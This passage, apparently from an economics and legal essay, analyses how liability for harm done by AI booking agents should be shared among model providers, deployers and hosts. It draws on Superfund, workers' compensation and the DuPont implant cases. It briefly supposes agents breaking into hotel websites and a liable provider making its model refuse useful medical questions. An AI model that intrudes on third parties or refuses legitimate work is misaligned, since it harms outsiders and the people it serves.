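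Adding the hosting operator makes the problem worse because three companies then share the loss. In practice, some contributors bear none of it. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that the human who approves an agent's last step may be liable while the designer of the memory software that caused the error is not.

### Ten thousand deployers

For many precautions, a provider has to pay the full price or go without. Suppose 10,000 deployers use a provider's model, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of a break-in that costs an outsider $2 million. The expected loss is $20,000 a year for each deployer and $200 million in all. The provider can halve the risk for a year by spending $50 million on a fix to the model. The fix prevents $100 million in expected losses, so society is better off with it.

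The fix would save a provider its share of $100 million in losses, so the provider will buy the fix only if it bears at least half. With a 6.7 per cent share, the provider would save only $6.7 million by buying the fix, so it would leave the model as it is. Dividing the loss by company value gave the provider a 60 per cent share in the same case, which would be enough. Under the benefit test, whether the provider fixes its model could therefore depend on how benefit is measured.

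The control test gives the provider more reason to invest in safety if courts blame the model's training for most break-ins. But the provider has to decide whether to buy the fix before any break-ins happen. If it expects courts to blame the deployers' settings in six cases out of ten, it expects to bear only 40 per cent of the losses, and it will not buy the fix.

A contract that limits a deployer's recourse to a year's fees can reduce the provider's share much further. If the deployers compensate the hotels and each deployer pays the provider $20,000 a year, the fix would save the provider at most $1 million by preventing 50 break-ins.

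### When customers will pay for the fix

A provider that bears none of the loss may still fix its model if its customers will pay for the fix. For example, if deployers are liable for the whole loss, a fix might save each of them $10,000 a year, and charging each $5,000 might cover its cost. The provider could then raise its fee by any amount between $5,000 and $10,000, and both sides would gain.

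In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) reaches a similar result with a formal model in which one provider sells access to several competing firms. Both can spend on safety training, and the provider's training helps every firm. Moving part of the firms' existing liability to the provider changes only the access fee, not safety spending. The provider charges more to cover the claims it now has to pay, and the firms accept the higher fee because they have fewer claims to pay themselves.

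If contracts always worked this well, the choice between the benefit test and the control test would make no difference to safety. In Tsoy's version with provider liability, the companies bargain over the fee and the firm's own safety spending together, so each gets what it bargained for. The firms also bear the full costs of accidents. Real deployers will often neither get what they bargained for nor bear those costs in full.

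The first difficulty is that a deployer cannot learn from its own experience whether the fix works, because break-ins are too rare. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that AI laboratories reveal so little about their testing that safety is checked largely by the laboratories themselves or by evaluators they hire. A deployer that cannot tell a fixed model from an unfixed one will pay the same for both, so the provider can keep its $50 million. Kierans and colleagues think careful developers would gain an advantage by documenting their work, which is plausible only if someone customers trust checks the documents.

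Timing can also weaken the provider's incentive. In Tsoy's model the provider spends on safety first and negotiates its fees afterwards. Once it has spent the $50 million, customers can bargain over the $10,000 saving as if the fix had cost nothing. If the provider can negotiate only 40 per cent of the saving, it collects $4,000 from each deployer, or $40 million in all. A provider that expects this will not build the fix, even though its customers would all be better off paying for it. This is probably a bigger problem with large customers than with the travel firm, which must take the listed price or go elsewhere.

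In Tsoy's analysis, total investment in safety is generally lower when firms use free, open-weight models. This is because each firm does its extra safety training alone, and nobody makes improvements that benefit every firm at once.

The most serious problem is that many deployers cannot pay the damages they would owe. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Suppose each deployer has only $500,000, so a $2 million judgment would bankrupt it. Its expected cost from break-ins is then $5,000 a year instead of $20,000, and the fix is worth only $2,500 to it. All 10,000 deployers together would pay $25 million, half of what the fix costs, so the provider won't build it. The other $75 million of benefit would go to hotels, which have no contract with the provider and no part in the negotiation.

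Compulsory insurance could help. An insurer covering the full $2 million would have to charge about $20,000 a year for the unfixed model and $10,000 for the fixed one, so the deployers would again be willing to pay for the fix. This works only if insurers can tell the two models apart, which would be easier for them than for a single deployer because they would see claims from thousands of customers.

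### When the cheap precaution is downstream

The result changes if the deployers can take the best precaution. Suppose the provider can do nothing more to the model, but each deployer can halve its risk by spending $1,000 a year to check what its agent is allowed to do. The checks would cost $10 million in all and prevent $100 million in expected losses. A deployer that is liable for the whole loss cuts its expected liability by $10,000 if it runs the check. Even a deployer with only $500,000 in assets cuts its expected liability by $2,500, which is more than the check costs, so it will still run the check.

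If the provider alone is liable, the deployers save nothing by running the check and have no reason to spend $1,000 on it. The provider would gain by paying them to run it, since a $1,000 discount for every deployer that does so would cost it $10 million and save it $100 million. But it has to know who runs the check. A provider that also operates the agent platform can build the check into the software and block any agent that has not passed it. One that sells only access to its model usually cannot see its customers' permissions, so it must rely on their promises and on audits.

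If both precautions are available, their effects overlap. Suppose each one halves whatever risk remains. Once every deployer runs the check, the expected loss falls from $200 million to $100 million. The provider's $50 million fix then saves only $50 million, so it is no longer clearly worthwhile. Lawmakers who looked only at the fix would overestimate its value by counting break-ins that deployers could prevent much more cheaply.

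### Making both companies careful

Now suppose the price of the fix falls to $40 million, so both precautions are worth buying. The traditional solution in the economics of tort law is to make one side strictly liable and hold the other to a standard of care. The provider would pay for every break-in unless the deployer had skipped the check, in which case the deployer would bear the loss.

Even if the provider has bought the fix, a deployer that skips the $1,000 check would face a half per cent chance of owing $2 million, an expected $10,000, so it would run the check. The provider would then have 10,000 careful customers and, without the fix, would expect to pay $100 million a year for their remaining break-ins. The fix would cut that to $50 million, so the provider would buy it. Both companies would take the right precautions, although the provider would pay for all the harm.

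The rule also requires less of small deployers than full liability does. With the fix in place, a deployer would run the check if it had more than $200,000 to lose, because a half per cent chance of losing $200,000 is an expected loss of $1,000.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, similarly favours giving outsiders a claim against both the developer and the deployer. Strict liability would fit the developer but be too rigid for the deployer, whose duty of care should grow as it learns more about the agent and its limits. Developers would then have a reason to explain their agents properly, since a well-informed deployer bears more of the responsibility. The risk is that a developer will give deployers too many warnings and then argue that they knew everything. Courts should give weight only to information that a deployer could have acted on.

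The opposite arrangement, with strict liability for deployers and a standard of care for the provider, also works in theory. But to apply Judge Hand's formula to the provider, a court would need figures that mostly only the provider has. The court can find out much more easily whether a travel firm checked its agent's permissions.

Courts need not accept common industry practice as the standard of care. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a tugboat's owner was held careless for not having a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. Herbosch argues that even an agent that outperforms humans should not escape scrutiny, because its developer might reasonably have made it better. But under a negligence rule, a court can only blame a company for leaving out a precaution that somebody has thought of, so a provider that never looked for a fix might not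 be careless for failing to install it. Under strict liability, the provider would pay for the break-ins anyway, which would give it a reason to look.

This rule still gives deployers too little reason to limit their use of the agent. Even with both the fix and the check, the expected loss from break-ins is $5,000 a year per deployer. The provider pays for that loss, so a careful deployer could double its use of the agent without paying for any of the extra break-ins. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Steven Shavell concluded that no ordinary liability rule leads both sides to choose the right levels of care and activity.

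Fees can partly solve this. If the provider charges by use, it can include the expected cost of break-ins in the price of each task, and deployers will drop tasks that are not worth the price. A flat subscription gives them no reason to drop those tasks. In Tsoy's model, however, the provider invests more in safety under subscriptions, because charging for each use discourages firms from using the AI model and leaves less profit to share. Liability law has little influence over how providers charge, since the companies choose their own pricing.

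### Charging both companies in full

Holmstrom's point about unbalanced budgets suggests a more radical rule, under which one company's payment doesn't reduce the other's damages. In a 2020 article on self-driving cars, Shavell proposed a form of strict liability in which damages go to the state, so each party to a collision can be liable for the full loss without anyone being compensated twice.

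Under this rule, the travel firm would pay the hotel $2 million and the provider would pay another $2 million to the state. Because each company would bear the whole loss, the provider would save all the losses that the fix prevented, whatever the deployers' share of the blame, and each deployer would save all the losses that the check prevented. A court would not need to divide responsibility between them.

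The companies would have strong reasons to get around such a rule. A provider could require its customers to reimburse it, leaving the deployer to pay $4 million and the provider nothing, so the law would have to void such clauses. The companies might also pay the hotel extra to keep quiet, since they would save $2 million if the state never found out. And because they would pay $4 million for $2 million of harm, prices would rise too far and some useful bookings would not happen. The state could correct this by returning the money in a way that did not depend on anyone's accident record.

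Schemes of Holmstrom's type have a further limit for small companies. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, notes that they give the best result when members care only about average outcomes, but not generally when members dislike risk. A large provider can treat a $2 million payment as a cost of business, while a travel firm with 30 employees could lose everything. Rasmusen found that a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone except one member when things go badly, works in more cases than any other contract that balances the budget, but it is hard to imagine a court choosing one of three companies to spare.

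Fines would be a more familiar way to get some of the same effect. If a deployer compensates the hotel and a regulator fines the provider for the same break-in, the provider has a reason to prevent it even though the hotel gets none of the fine. But the fine would have to rise with the harm, because a fine based on the provider's turnover stays the same when a fix prevents 50 more break-ins.

### When deployers cannot pay

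In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) find that holding manufacturers liable for harm their customers do to strangers is not desirable if the customers have plenty of money. Those customers bear the cost of the harm themselves, so they are willing to pay for a safer product, as the deployers in the earlier example were willing to pay $5,000 each. This result counts against making providers liable for everything, though it applies best to buyers who can judge how safe the product is.

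If the customers are alike and have limited assets, the best rule in Hay and Spier's model is "residual-manufacturer liability", under which the customer pays what it can and the manufacturer pays the rest. In the example, each deployer would pay its $500,000 and the provider would add $1.5 million. The $50 million fix would then save the provider $75 million, so the provider would buy it without help from its customers. If only the deployers have a useful precaution, each would save $2,500 by running the $1,000 check. The rule also doesn't require a court to decide what a careful provider or deployer would have done.

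The AI LEAD Act uses the reverse order, making the developer pay first and the deployer pay if the developer can't. That protects the victim in much the same way, but a deployer that expects the developer to pay has less reason to be careful.

Hay and Spier find that residual liability distorts how much of the product people buy when the customers who value it most are also more, or less, likely to cause harm. Suppose the travel firms that gain most from booking agents also send them after the hardest bookings. A provider that charges every firm the same fee must raise it to cover break-ins by those firms' agents. The higher fee drives away cautious firms that gain less from the agent, even though their use of it was worthwhile.

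A deployer could also put its agents in a subsidiary with almost no money, leaving the provider to pay nearly all the damages. The provider can protect itself by requiring deployers to carry insurance. This is far easier for a provider than for a hotel, since the provider already has a contract with every deployer.

The rule also depends on the provider being able to pay. If one flaw let agents break into hotels for all 10,000 deployers in the same weekend, the harm would total $20 billion, of which the deployers would owe $5 billion and the provider $15 billion. A provider with $3 billion could lose only a fifth of its share, so it would spend too little on preventing this kind of event, even though it had the full incentive to prevent ordinary break-ins.

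### Should hosts pay the shortfall too?

Research on banks suggests caution about making the cloud company or other host pay when the provider cannot cover the loss. *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford, 1995) studies a polluting company that might be unable to pay for its accidents, the lender that finances it and the victims. Making the lender fully liable can increase the number of accidents. The lender charges more to cover the risk, so the company's owner keeps less money when there is no accident and therefore has less to lose by having one.

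The same could happen to a small operator that rents its computers. Suppose it earns $200,000 in a year without a break-in and goes bankrupt if there is one. A precaution costing $3,500 would cut the risk from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. That reduction is worth $4,000 to the operator, so it takes the precaution.

Suppose the host is liable for the whole $2 million and adds $80,000 to its charges to cover a 4 per cent risk. The operator then keeps only $120,000 in a good year, so the precaution is worth just $2,400 to the operator, which stops taking it. If the host were liable for a quarter of the loss, it would add at most $20,000. The precaution would still be worth at least $3,600, so the operator would take it, and the victim would get $500,000 from the host.

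Pitchford similarly finds that partial lender liability, or a rule requiring the owner to invest a minimum amount of its own money, works better than either full liability or none. Partial liability can also bring victims more money from the lender than a minimum-investment rule does. Pitchford (2001) accepted, in a reply to other economists' comments, that the harmful effect is smaller when the lender has deep pockets and a strong bargaining position.

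Unlike lenders, hosts can sometimes prevent the harm themselves. For a cloud company that only rents out computers, Pitchford's analysis is a good reason for limited liability, or for requiring small operators to hold insurance. The argument is much weaker for a company that sells an agent platform and designs the safeguards, because that company can respond to full liability by improving the safeguards as well as by raising its prices.

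### Rules aimed only at deployers

Lawmakers might prefer to regulate deployers because the harm happens during deployment. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in a model that a weak minimum safety standard for deployers can make the final product less safe than no standard. The model doesn't include victims or damages, but the result still bears on liability because a negligence rule for deployers also sets a minimum level of care.

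In the simplest version, a provider develops a model to some level of safety, and a specialist company that adapts it can then raise that level. Each company's cost equals the square of the improvement it makes, and the product's revenue equals its final level of safety. The companies agree in advance how to share the revenue.

Suppose the companies share it equally and there is no regulation. Each adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

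Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The provider responds by adding nothing. The specialist then has to reach 0.49 alone, and it does so because a profit of 0.005 is still better than giving up. The provider's profit rises to 0.245, and the product is slightly less safe than before.

Without the rule, the provider would have lost money by doing this, because the specialist would still have added only 0.25 and the provider's half of the revenue would have fallen to 0.125. The rule removes that risk by forcing the specialist to make up most of what the provider leaves out.

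Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard has this effect whenever the two companies share the revenue and have costs of this form. Standards for both companies can do much better. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. A promise between the companies would not achieve this, because once the provider had done its part, the specialist would earn more by stopping short of 1.

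Tsoy's model does not show this backfiring effect, which Tsoy attributes to the earlier paper's simplified costs and less direct treatment of competition and bargaining. The two models also differ in how firms respond when a provider cuts back on safety. In Tsoy's model, firms that do some safety training of their own make up the whole difference without any rule, so a standard below the level they would choose anyway has no effect. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the specialist makes up the difference only when the law requires it.

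Neither model quite fits an agent's tendency to break into websites, because a travel firm cannot train that tendency out of another company's AI. If the law held deployers to a standard they could not meet alone, some would stop using agents, and the provider would have to invest enough in safety to keep them as customers. The danger that Laufer and colleagues describe is greatest when the standard is modest and deployers can only just meet it on their own.

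### Can a provider be liable for too much?

Herbosch shares Ramakrishnan's concern that companies liable for all the harm their products cause will hold back useful ones, because they cannot charge for all the benefit. For example, a car that brakes better protects other road users, who pay nothing for it, and a tool that speeds up drug research may help patients years later.

Suppose the provider with 10,000 deployers makes $120 million a year before paying for any break-ins, and its model also brings $400 million of benefits to people who pay nothing for it. If the provider is liable for everything, its cheapest option is to buy the $50 million fix and pay the remaining $100 million of damages, which leaves it losing $30 million a year. It can raise its fees by up to what its customers gain from the model, but they will not pay for benefits to others. If it closes, society loses at least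 $370 million a year.

If the damages are cut too far, the provider has no reason to buy the fix. If it had to pay only 40 per cent of them, it would stay in business, but it would make $40 million without the fix and $30 million with it. At 60 per cent, it would stay in business and buy the fix. Lawmakers could find that figure only if they knew the provider's costs, and outsiders would still bear $40 million of the losses. Herbosch recognises this difficulty, because victims who do not know that an agent is involved cannot protect themselves. He suggests that society could bear part of the cost through compulsory insurance or government subsidies.

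A fixed subsidy works better in this example. If the provider received $40 million a year regardless of the number of break-ins, it would lose $40 million without the fix and make $10 million with it. It would buy the fix and stay in business, and every victim would receive full compensation. An insurance scheme that charged every provider the same premium would fail for the same reason as a flat levy.

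A fixed subsidy does not solve the problem Ramakrishnan raises, that a liable provider may make its model refuse useful medical questions. This problem matters less for a booking agent. Most of the agent's benefit goes to the firms that pay for it and to their clients, so its provider can recover the cost of liability through its fees.

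## How firms in other industries responded when liability moved

The models in the previous section mostly assume that a company facing liability will buy a precaution, raise its price or go out of business. Real companies can also arrange for someone else to be liable. Economists have measured these responses in other industries, mainly after chemical leaks, workplace deaths and failed medical devices. How well their results apply to a model provider depends on how closely its position resembles that of a chemical company or an employer.

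### When parent companies stopped being liable

Superfund, a 1980 US law, makes the "owners or operators" of a contaminated site pay to clean it up. The average clean-up costs $43 million, which can be more than the polluter is worth, so if the polluter is a subsidiary, the government will try to collect from its parent. For years, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent counted as an operator. Some required only that it had the power to control the subsidiary, while others required that it had used that power. The rest applied ordinary company law, under which a parent pays only if it has abused the separation between the two companies, for example to commit fraud.

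The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) that a parent company is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting plant itself. It can appoint the subsidiary's directors, approve its budget and set its general policies without becoming liable.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the ruling as a natural experiment because the ruling gave parent companies new protection in the half of the country where courts had used the broader tests, and changed little elsewhere. They compared plants in the two areas from 1994 to 2003, using the plants' own reports to the Environmental Protection Agency. The sample covers 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants with the same parent and plants using the same chemicals, so a parent's money troubles or falling demand for a chemical should not explain the result.

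In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parent companies had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5 to 9 per cent relative to the others. They did not produce noticeably more or hire more people, but they made 15 to 17 per cent fewer of the changes to equipment and processes that cut waste. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, and most of the increase came from the subsidiaries least able to pay for a clean-up. Both facts suggest that the change in liability caused the increase.

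The data have weaknesses. Companies reported their own emissions, though government audits found fairly small errors. About 85 per cent of the records show no ground pollution, so the estimated percentage increase depends partly on how Akey and Appel treated the zeros. The protected plants were in only seven of the eleven court regions, and something else might have changed there at the same time. Akey and Appel still found an increase when they dropped one region at a time.

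The kind of control the parents kept is the detail that matters most for AI. They could still approve or refuse spending on cleaner equipment, but the court asked only who ran the plant. A model provider is in a similar position with the hotel, because it decides how much to spend on safety training but may not run the agent. If courts asked only who ran the agent, the provider would escape liability even though it still made the most important decision.

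The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI agents. A parent owns its subsidiary and receives its profits, while the provider only sells to the travel firm. The provider also has more reason to protect its reputation, because the hotel will notice its break-in within days, while a buried chemical may go unnoticed for decades.

A later ruling moved liability the other way. In the 2008 *Apex Oil* case, a US court made it harder for companies to escape some clean-up duties through bankruptcy, which left less money for their creditors. According to *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022), lenders charged the affected firms more, and firms near bankruptcy cut their emissions of the chemicals concerned. These creditors could lose only what they had lent, which is closer to the partial liability that Pitchford favours than to the full liability that Pitchford warns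 can cause more accidents. The result gives some support to making hosts pay part of a loss.

### Handing the dangerous work to someone else

A company can also leave dangerous work to a firm with few assets to lose. When the work causes disease long after exposure, the damages can be enormous, and a small firm that did the work may have closed by the time workers fall ill. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) tests whether large firms were separating off such work by studying how many small firms entered each US industry between 1967 and 1980.

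In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Hansmann and Kraakman report that Ringleb and Wiggins found small firms forming noticeably faster in the more hazardous industries than elsewhere. They add that Ringleb and Wiggins do not say how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb similarly found, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, that companies liable for workers' exposure to hazardous materials were more likely to outsource parts of their production, and that small firms' share of the work grew.

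Counts of new firms do not show why people started them. Congress created a federal workplace safety agency in 1970, in the middle of the period, and small firms may have expected fewer inspections. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, by Anna Alberini and David Austin, casts further doubt. It compares US states that made polluters strictly liable with states that did not, over time. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes under strict liability, but their number did not necessarily grow. Spills became rarer and less severe overall, though this result appears only when the analysis allows for the possibility that a state's spill record influenced its choice of law.

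Oil companies made their motives clearer. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, Congress passed a law in 1990 that effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for spills. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) reports that Shell and Elf Aquitaine said they would send less oil to the United States in tankers they owned or managed. It also reports that Kyle McAlister, a Texas trader, offered to own refiners' oil until it reached them, and so carry the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Companies with a single ship owned 29.6 per cent of the ocean-going tankers in the US trade in 1980 and 45.5 per cent in 1991, though much of that increase may have come before the 1990 law.

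A business like McAlister's could arise in AI. A company with no assets could charge a small fee to be the official deployer of other people's agents. If liability depended only on who had set up and supervised the agent, the travel firm could pay this company to make its bookings, and the hotel would have no one to sue who could pay damages. The benefit test works better here because the travel firm would still collect the commissions. A non-delegable duty would also defeat the scheme, if the travel firm owed one.

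Some firms respond to the threat of liability by growing. Gormley and Matsa (2010), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, studied firms that learned they might be liable for exposing workers to a carcinogen. These firms, especially those with weak finances, tended to buy large, unrelated businesses. The purchases could leave more money for victims but would not make the original work safer.

### Giving up control to avoid liability

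Franchisors face a difficult choice about control because uniform standards are a large part of what they sell. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), a franchisee's teenage employee alleged that her supervisor had sexually harassed her, and she also sued the franchisor. The California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that Domino's was not liable because, although it had detailed rules for running the restaurant, it had not kept control over hiring, discipline and everyday supervision of the franchisee's staff. The decision gives franchisors a reason to leave staff matters alone, even where their help would prevent harassment.

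There is some evidence that franchisors respond this way. In 2015 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees collective bargaining, made it easier for one company to count as a joint employer of another's staff. Trade groups then reported that franchisors were giving franchisees less training and advice, to avoid looking like employers. The reports relied on surveys and interviews by an industry that was lobbying against the rule, so they are much weaker evidence than the emissions data.

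To cut costs, many American health insurers in the 1990s reviewed the treatments that doctors proposed. In *Petrovich v. Share Health Plan* (1999), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a health plan could be vicariously liable for its doctors' malpractice if it controlled them closely enough. Many plans loosened their controls at about this time. But patients and employers were also demanding a wider choice of doctors, and federal law blocked many other claims against plans that employers provided. Nobody can say with confidence how much of the change was due to liability.

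Jennifer Arlen and Bentley MacLeod have argued that making organisations liable only for people they directly control discourages them from exercising control even where it would prevent harm. This argument does not depend on the two cases above. The easiest way for a provider to give up control is to stop monitoring. If reading the logs of its customers' agents made it liable for what the agents did, it would have a reason not to read them, and would miss the pattern of break-ins that no single travel firm can see. A rule that treats the power to monitor as control, whether or not the provider uses it, avoids this problem. The EU's Product Liability Directive takes this approach to software updates.

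Publishing a model's weights is a more complete way to give up control. Whether companies would do this to avoid liability depends on what else they would lose. A provider that relies on access fees would lose most of its income by publishing its best model. A company that makes its money from advertising or chips would lose much less, and some of these companies already publish models for other reasons. Liability for the decision to publish, as in the ARCH Act, would remove the legal advantage of publishing without stopping releases that companies still thought worthwhile.

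### Employers who pay without fault

Workers' compensation laws, which 43 American states adopted between 1911 and 1921, made businesses pay for workplace accidents whether or not anyone proved fault. Before these laws, the family of a worker killed on the job received an average of about half a year's pay, counting the many families who received nothing. Under the new laws, families received between two and eight years' pay in most states.

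Economists disagree about how much safer this made the work. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) reviews the studies. James Chelius examined deaths from machinery in 26 states from 1900 to 1940 and found that they fell after states adopted the new laws. Buffum repeated the analysis with more control variables and found a smaller fall, which could have been due to chance. Buffum also found fewer railway accidents after a 1906 federal law removed some of the defences that railway companies had used against injured workers.

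In coal mining, the result was the opposite. Fishback studied 23 states from 1903 to 1930 and found that workers' compensation raised the rate of fatal accidents by 28 per cent. Better reporting may explain some of the increase, but Fishback and Kantor think the way miners worked explains more. Miners were paid by the ton, worked in remote parts of the mine, and had to prop up the roof themselves. Once they knew their families would receive compensation, they had less reason to stop loading coal and set another prop. A factory owner could prevent injuries by putting a guard over a blade, but a mining company could have prevented roof falls only by sending supervisors through the tunnels all day, which cost more than paying the claims.

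The best-known modern estimate comes from Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi, in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (1989). They combined a 1982 survey of American households with new federal data on deaths at work, and estimated that the fatality rate would be more than 20 per cent higher without workers' compensation. Every state had such a scheme by 1982, so they extrapolated the figure from differences in benefits. They also found that employers recovered much of the cost by paying lower wages.

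Logue's scheme for AI injuries copies workers' compensation, so the experience of the coal mines is a reason for caution about it. A provider that trains a model not to attack websites is like the factory owner, because it can put in one safeguard that works for every customer. But a provider that has to pay for the careless settings of 10,000 travel firms is more like the coal company, because it would have to watch each firm. This supports the previous section's rule that a careless deployer bears the loss.

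Two features of workers' compensation would be hard to copy for AI agents. The employer and the injured worker already know each other, whereas the hotel may not know whose agent broke in. Employers with more accidents also generally paid higher premiums. That worked because people notice and count deaths at work, but no one keeps a comparable count of the losses that AI agents cause.

### The suppliers who stopped supplying

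Medical implants offer the closest parallel to a model provider facing claims over its customers' products. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants, each of which contained about five cents' worth of a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. The implants began to break apart in patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had far more money. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

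Galasso and Luo (2019) report in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* that DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and most gave the fear of lawsuits as their main reason. The suppliers' withdrawal affected makers of heart valves and pacemakers that had no connection to Vitek.

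Galasso and Luo counted patent applications from 1985 to 1995 in 2,696 categories of medical device. They left out jaw and breast implants, where patients had lost confidence in the products themselves. Patenting in the other implant categories was 36 per cent lower after 1990 than it would have been if it had kept pace with other devices. Applications to market the riskiest class of implants fell by about half, on their preferred estimate. Patenting by the polymer makers did not fall, since implants were a tiny part of their business.

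Galasso and Luo have some evidence against two other possible explanations: patients' fears about implants in general, and the device makers' own fear of being sued. Hospital records show no fall in the number of implant operations, and foreign implant makers, who could still buy materials outside the United States, cut back less than American ones. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but this figure is only illustrative because it does not count the injuries those devices might have caused.

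Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain when a supplier will leave the market instead of just raising its prices. Suppose the most that each buyer would pay for a unit of material is spread evenly between nothing and $1. With no liability, the supplier does best by charging 50 cents, and half of the buyers buy. If each unit brings 40 cents of expected legal costs, the best price is 70 cents and only 30 per cent buy. If expected legal costs reach $1 per unit, the supplier cannot make money at any price, so it leaves.

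Implant makers would surely have paid far more than five cents, so other obstacles must have mattered. Suppliers sold through wholesalers, and buyers could get the same polymer second-hand, so it was hard to charge implant makers a special price. Nobody could estimate the risk well enough to write a contract around it. Suppliers also had little reason to try to solve these problems, because the whole implant market was worth only about 0.005 per cent of what they earned elsewhere.

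Galasso and Luo write that the same thing could happen in AI, because large suppliers sell one general-purpose product to many small firms that might go bankrupt. The parallel holds up to a point, since the provider in the hotel case would also be the richest defendant and also sells to thousands of businesses whose products it has never seen.

But an AI provider can do several things that DuPont could not. It sells directly to account holders and bills them by use, so it can charge more for agents with payment cards than for agents that draft letters. It can see the requests that pass through its own computers and cut off a dangerous customer. Most importantly, it can change how the model behaves, whereas the fault in DuPont's case apparently lay not in its polymer but in the implants Vitek made with it. Providers also earn too much from agents to treat them as a sideline. A provider might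 still abandon a small, risky use, such as agents that adjust insulin doses, which resembles the implant market much more closely.

Withdrawal would also have different consequences. Implants benefited the patients who ran the risk, so the same people lost out when there were fewer new implants. The hotel gains nothing from the travel firm's agent, and if providers stopped their agents from trying to book sold-out hotels, a few travellers would lose out. But only a handful of companies make the strongest models. If two or three of them refused to serve a medical use, some customers would probably switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

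Congress responded to the shortage in 1998 by exempting suppliers of raw materials and components from liability for implants, unless they had helped to design or make the implant or their own material was defective. Patenting recovered to its earlier level over four or five years. It did not rise above that level to make up for the lost years, which suggests that firms had abandoned projects rather than postponed them. The exemption may not explain all of the recovery, because implant makers had also found new suppliers and offered them better indemnities.

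A similar exemption for AI would suit a cloud company that only rents out computers, and perhaps the maker of an open-weight model that a customer later retrained. It would not suit the provider in the hotel case, because the provider's own training gave the model its tendency to break into websites, which makes the model comparable to a defective material under the 1998 law.

### What insurers will cover

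Insurers have started to withdraw from some AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI, available from January 2026. The broadest removes generative AI from general liability policies, which pay for injuries, property damage and wrongs such as defamation. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley also asked regulators to approve their own exclusions. Berkley's applied to almost any use of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion.

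These exclusions would matter most if an agent caused an injury or a fire. A general liability policy would do little to protect the travel firm against the hotel's claim, because these policies rarely cover purely financial loss. The firm would need cyber or professional liability insurance, and some of the new exclusions apply to professional policies too.

Insurers worry less about one large claim than about thousands at the same time. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could cope with a $400 million loss at one company, but not with a single provider's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once. This is an example of Logue's third condition. The exclusions show that insurers have few past claims to calculate a price from and fear one flaw in a widely used model, so they are weak evidence that AI agents are dangerous on average.

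Some insurers are starting to cover AI. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling AI cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025. It assesses a system before insuring it, and pays if the system later performs much worse. If a chatbot gave correct answers 95 per cent of the time when Armilla tested it and later fell to 85 per cent, the policy could pay for the resulting losses. But if a travel firm insured an agent that had always tended to break into websites, the firm might still have to argue about whether the agent had got any worse.

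The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, sells insurance for AI agents and ties it to a safety standard called AIUC-1. To earn and keep the certificate, a company must have its agent tested regularly for problems such as leaking data, inventing facts and obeying malicious instructions. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced cover of this kind in early 2026.

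This roughly meets the need, in the example with 10,000 deployers, for an insurer that can tell a safer agent from a riskier one. It is too early in this market to know whether insured agents do less harm. The requirements also fall mostly on the company that sells or deploys the agent, so they affect the provider only if insurers start to charge more for agents that run on its model.

### Would liability slow useful AI?

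The implant industry gives opponents of provider liability a strong argument. The suppliers left even though courts never found DuPont liable at trial, so the cost and uncertainty of lawsuits were enough to drive them out. Small firms could also suffer more. Patenting fell across firms of every size, but it fell least at the six largest device makers, which could offer suppliers better guarantees. Required safety testing would also take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If an insurer required tests that cost $200,000 a year, they would take 0.02 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $1 billion and 10 per cent at one that earns $2 million.

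However, Galasso and Luo describe two earlier studies of other industries that are more favourable to liability. Viscusi and Moore found that large American firms in the 1980s that paid more for liability insurance also spent a larger share of their sales on research. This is only a correlation, since the firms may differ in other ways. Galasso and Luo themselves found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims, apparently because doctors had less reason to want safer devices.

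In their more recent *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo matched lawsuits to new products at leading medical device firms. Companies introduced fewer new products in the categories where patients were suing, even if they had not been sued themselves. But they did not patent less overall, and they seem to have developed safer devices. If AI companies responded the same way, they would release fewer booking agents for a while and put more work into agents that don't interfere with other guests' reservations.

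Whether that slows useful AI depends on which agents disappear. Losing the agent in the earlier example, which saved $6 a booking and caused $10 of harm, would be a gain. The implant makers lost good products along with bad ones because suppliers refused everyone. A provider is less likely to refuse everyone if the law makes clear what it is liable for. DuPont spent ten years in court even though its lawyers had believed the law already protected it.

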